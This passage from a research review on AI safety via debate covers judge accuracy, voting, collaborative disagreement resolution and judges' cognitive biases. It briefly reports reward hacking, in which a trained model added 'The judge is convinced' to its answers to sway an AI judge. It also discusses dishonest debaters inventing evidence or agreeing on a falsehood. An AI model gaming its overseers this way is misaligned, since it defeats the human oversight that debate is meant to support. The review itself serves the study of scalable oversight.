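However, the debate group started unusually low, while the other four groups began between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. If many of the debate group's members had guessed and been unlucky, guessing again would have brought the group back towards 50% without any debate. This regression to the mean could account for up to 9 of the 16 points. Judging from the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

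People in another group read a debate in the same way and then discussed it with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% at the start to 63.0% after the debate, before any discussion. An unlucky start can't explain that rise, though it was not significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = .118). The two groups together still make it fairly likely that debate helped.

Judges were right more often when they were confident after the debate. Across both groups, about 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Developers could therefore discard the less confident judgements. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judgements. Judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 points more than the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

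Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might correct for individual bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining individual answers into group verdicts. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the group was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant.

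Voting can improve on individual judges if they make different mistakes. If three judges each have a 61% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 66% of the time:

3 × 0.61² − 2 × 0.61³ ≈ 0.66

The same formula turns 45% accuracy into 43%, so a vote lowers accuracy when most judges start out wrong. Debate first has to bring the typical judge above 50%, a threshold similar to the one Irving and Askell had in mind. Discussing the debate did not help, as accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

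Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. Some participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 1.0), so the experiment does not support their claim. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because the plausible range for the final figure was 49% to 67%.

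### When the judge is an AI

People can't judge every debate that training would require, so weaker AIs would probably have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on such judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

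The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if it had been given the true belief (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it had been given the false one (13.1% to 8.1%). It may simply have been following its instructions rather than becoming entrenched. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated particular people and their views on COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

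Discussion among AI judges worked better in panels of different models than in panels of copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 20 combinations its researchers reviewed, at least 70% of judges' errors were of this kind. A model can learn to exploit this tendency during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model with no opponent learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its answers. More debate partly made up for a weak judge. When the first debater could reply to its opponent's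 criticism, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge that saw no reply.

### Helping the AIs to agree

A debate leaves the judge to choose between two arguments that may both be hard to follow. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the AIs first work together to narrow their disagreement. Two AIs with different answers exchange arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and the judge reads the exchange. In the debate about the Great Wall, the crux would be how fine a detail the eye can see, which Anna could look up.

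Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two AIs had disagreed and one was right. The judges were small AI models that could answer only about 20% correctly on their own. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time after the AIs had worked together, 49.2% after an ordinary debate, and 57.0% after reading separate advice from each AI.

The judges contributed little to this result. The AIs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judges' accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the AIs had agreed on the right answer. Always believing the more accurate AI in each pair would have given an accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than the judges achieved.

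The benefit also varied with the models. Working together beat debate by 21.3 points when the AIs were GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but by only 4.3 points when they were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, separate advice did better than either method. Judges that were stronger to begin with did slightly better with ordinary debate.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest, and warn that they may agree on a wrong answer. This is a serious limitation in a method for supervising AIs that might be dishonest. If both AIs settle on the same falsehood, the judge hears it from two experts instead of one bad consultant. It might be safer to keep the AIs on opposing sides but require them to finish by naming the crux of their disagreement and explaining how the judge could check it. The experiments did not include that version, or any human judges.

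### What belief-change research suggests about judges

A judge has to pick an answer, so a change of belief that doesn't cross the midpoint has no effect on the verdict. For example, most of the conspiracy believers who talked with Costello and colleagues' evidence-giving AI stayed above the midpoint. Developers could give debaters credit for these partial changes by basing their reward on the judge's confidence. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters this way, using the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to each debater's answer. If Anna went from 80% to 69% sure of the falsehood, the honest debater would lose the verdict but score better than if Anna's belief had not changed.

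Many judges will have no stake in the answer, unlike a person defending a political opinion or a conspiracy theory. They have less reason to look for faults on only one side, so the findings on motivated reasoning probably apply less to them. Those findings matter more when the question is political, or when the answer would embarrass a group the judge belongs to. Rahman and colleagues' judges did have views about COVID-19, but they mostly evaluated narrow claims that aren't central to anyone's identity.

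Evidence seems to matter here too, as long as judges can trust it. Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked the genuine quotations. The researchers point out that without this tool, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. An opponent can also respond to statements that are true but misleading. If one AI truthfully tells Anna that astronauts have photographed the wall from orbit, the other can add that an astronaut in orbit is much closer to the wall than one on the Moon.

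Persuasiveness may become an advantage when an AI has an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made a single AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges reached worse verdicts when a consultant arguing alone was more persuasive, but better verdicts when opposing debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more.

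That advantage is not guaranteed with human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people and found that presentation style moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured, whether that side was right or wrong. They had kept only debates in which style swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. The debates were about detective stories. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The gap may exist only because more careful judges were more likely to mention such evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist of things to consider, but have not tested one.

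Developers could also tell judges before a debate that they will have to justify their verdict, since advance notice was what helped in the experiments Kunda reviewed. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification at the end of every session, so we can't tell from their results whether it made a difference. It would also be easy to ask judges to consider the opposite of the view they favour, which these debate experiments did not try.

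The effect of asking judges to explain their own view before a debate is harder to predict. Judges who tried and failed might become more open to correction, but Humiston found that people who had tried to explain a policy were harder to persuade. Listing reasons for a mistaken view might strengthen it. Even giving a first answer could make judges reluctant to change it, and both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked every judge for one.

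Researchers could randomly assign judges to four groups, which before the debate would give no opinion, only an answer, an answer with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. They could compare the no-opinion group with the others on final accuracy. In the other three groups, they should count wrong answers that judges corrected separately from right answers that judges changed to wrong ones, because a prompt that increased both might only have made judges easier to sway.
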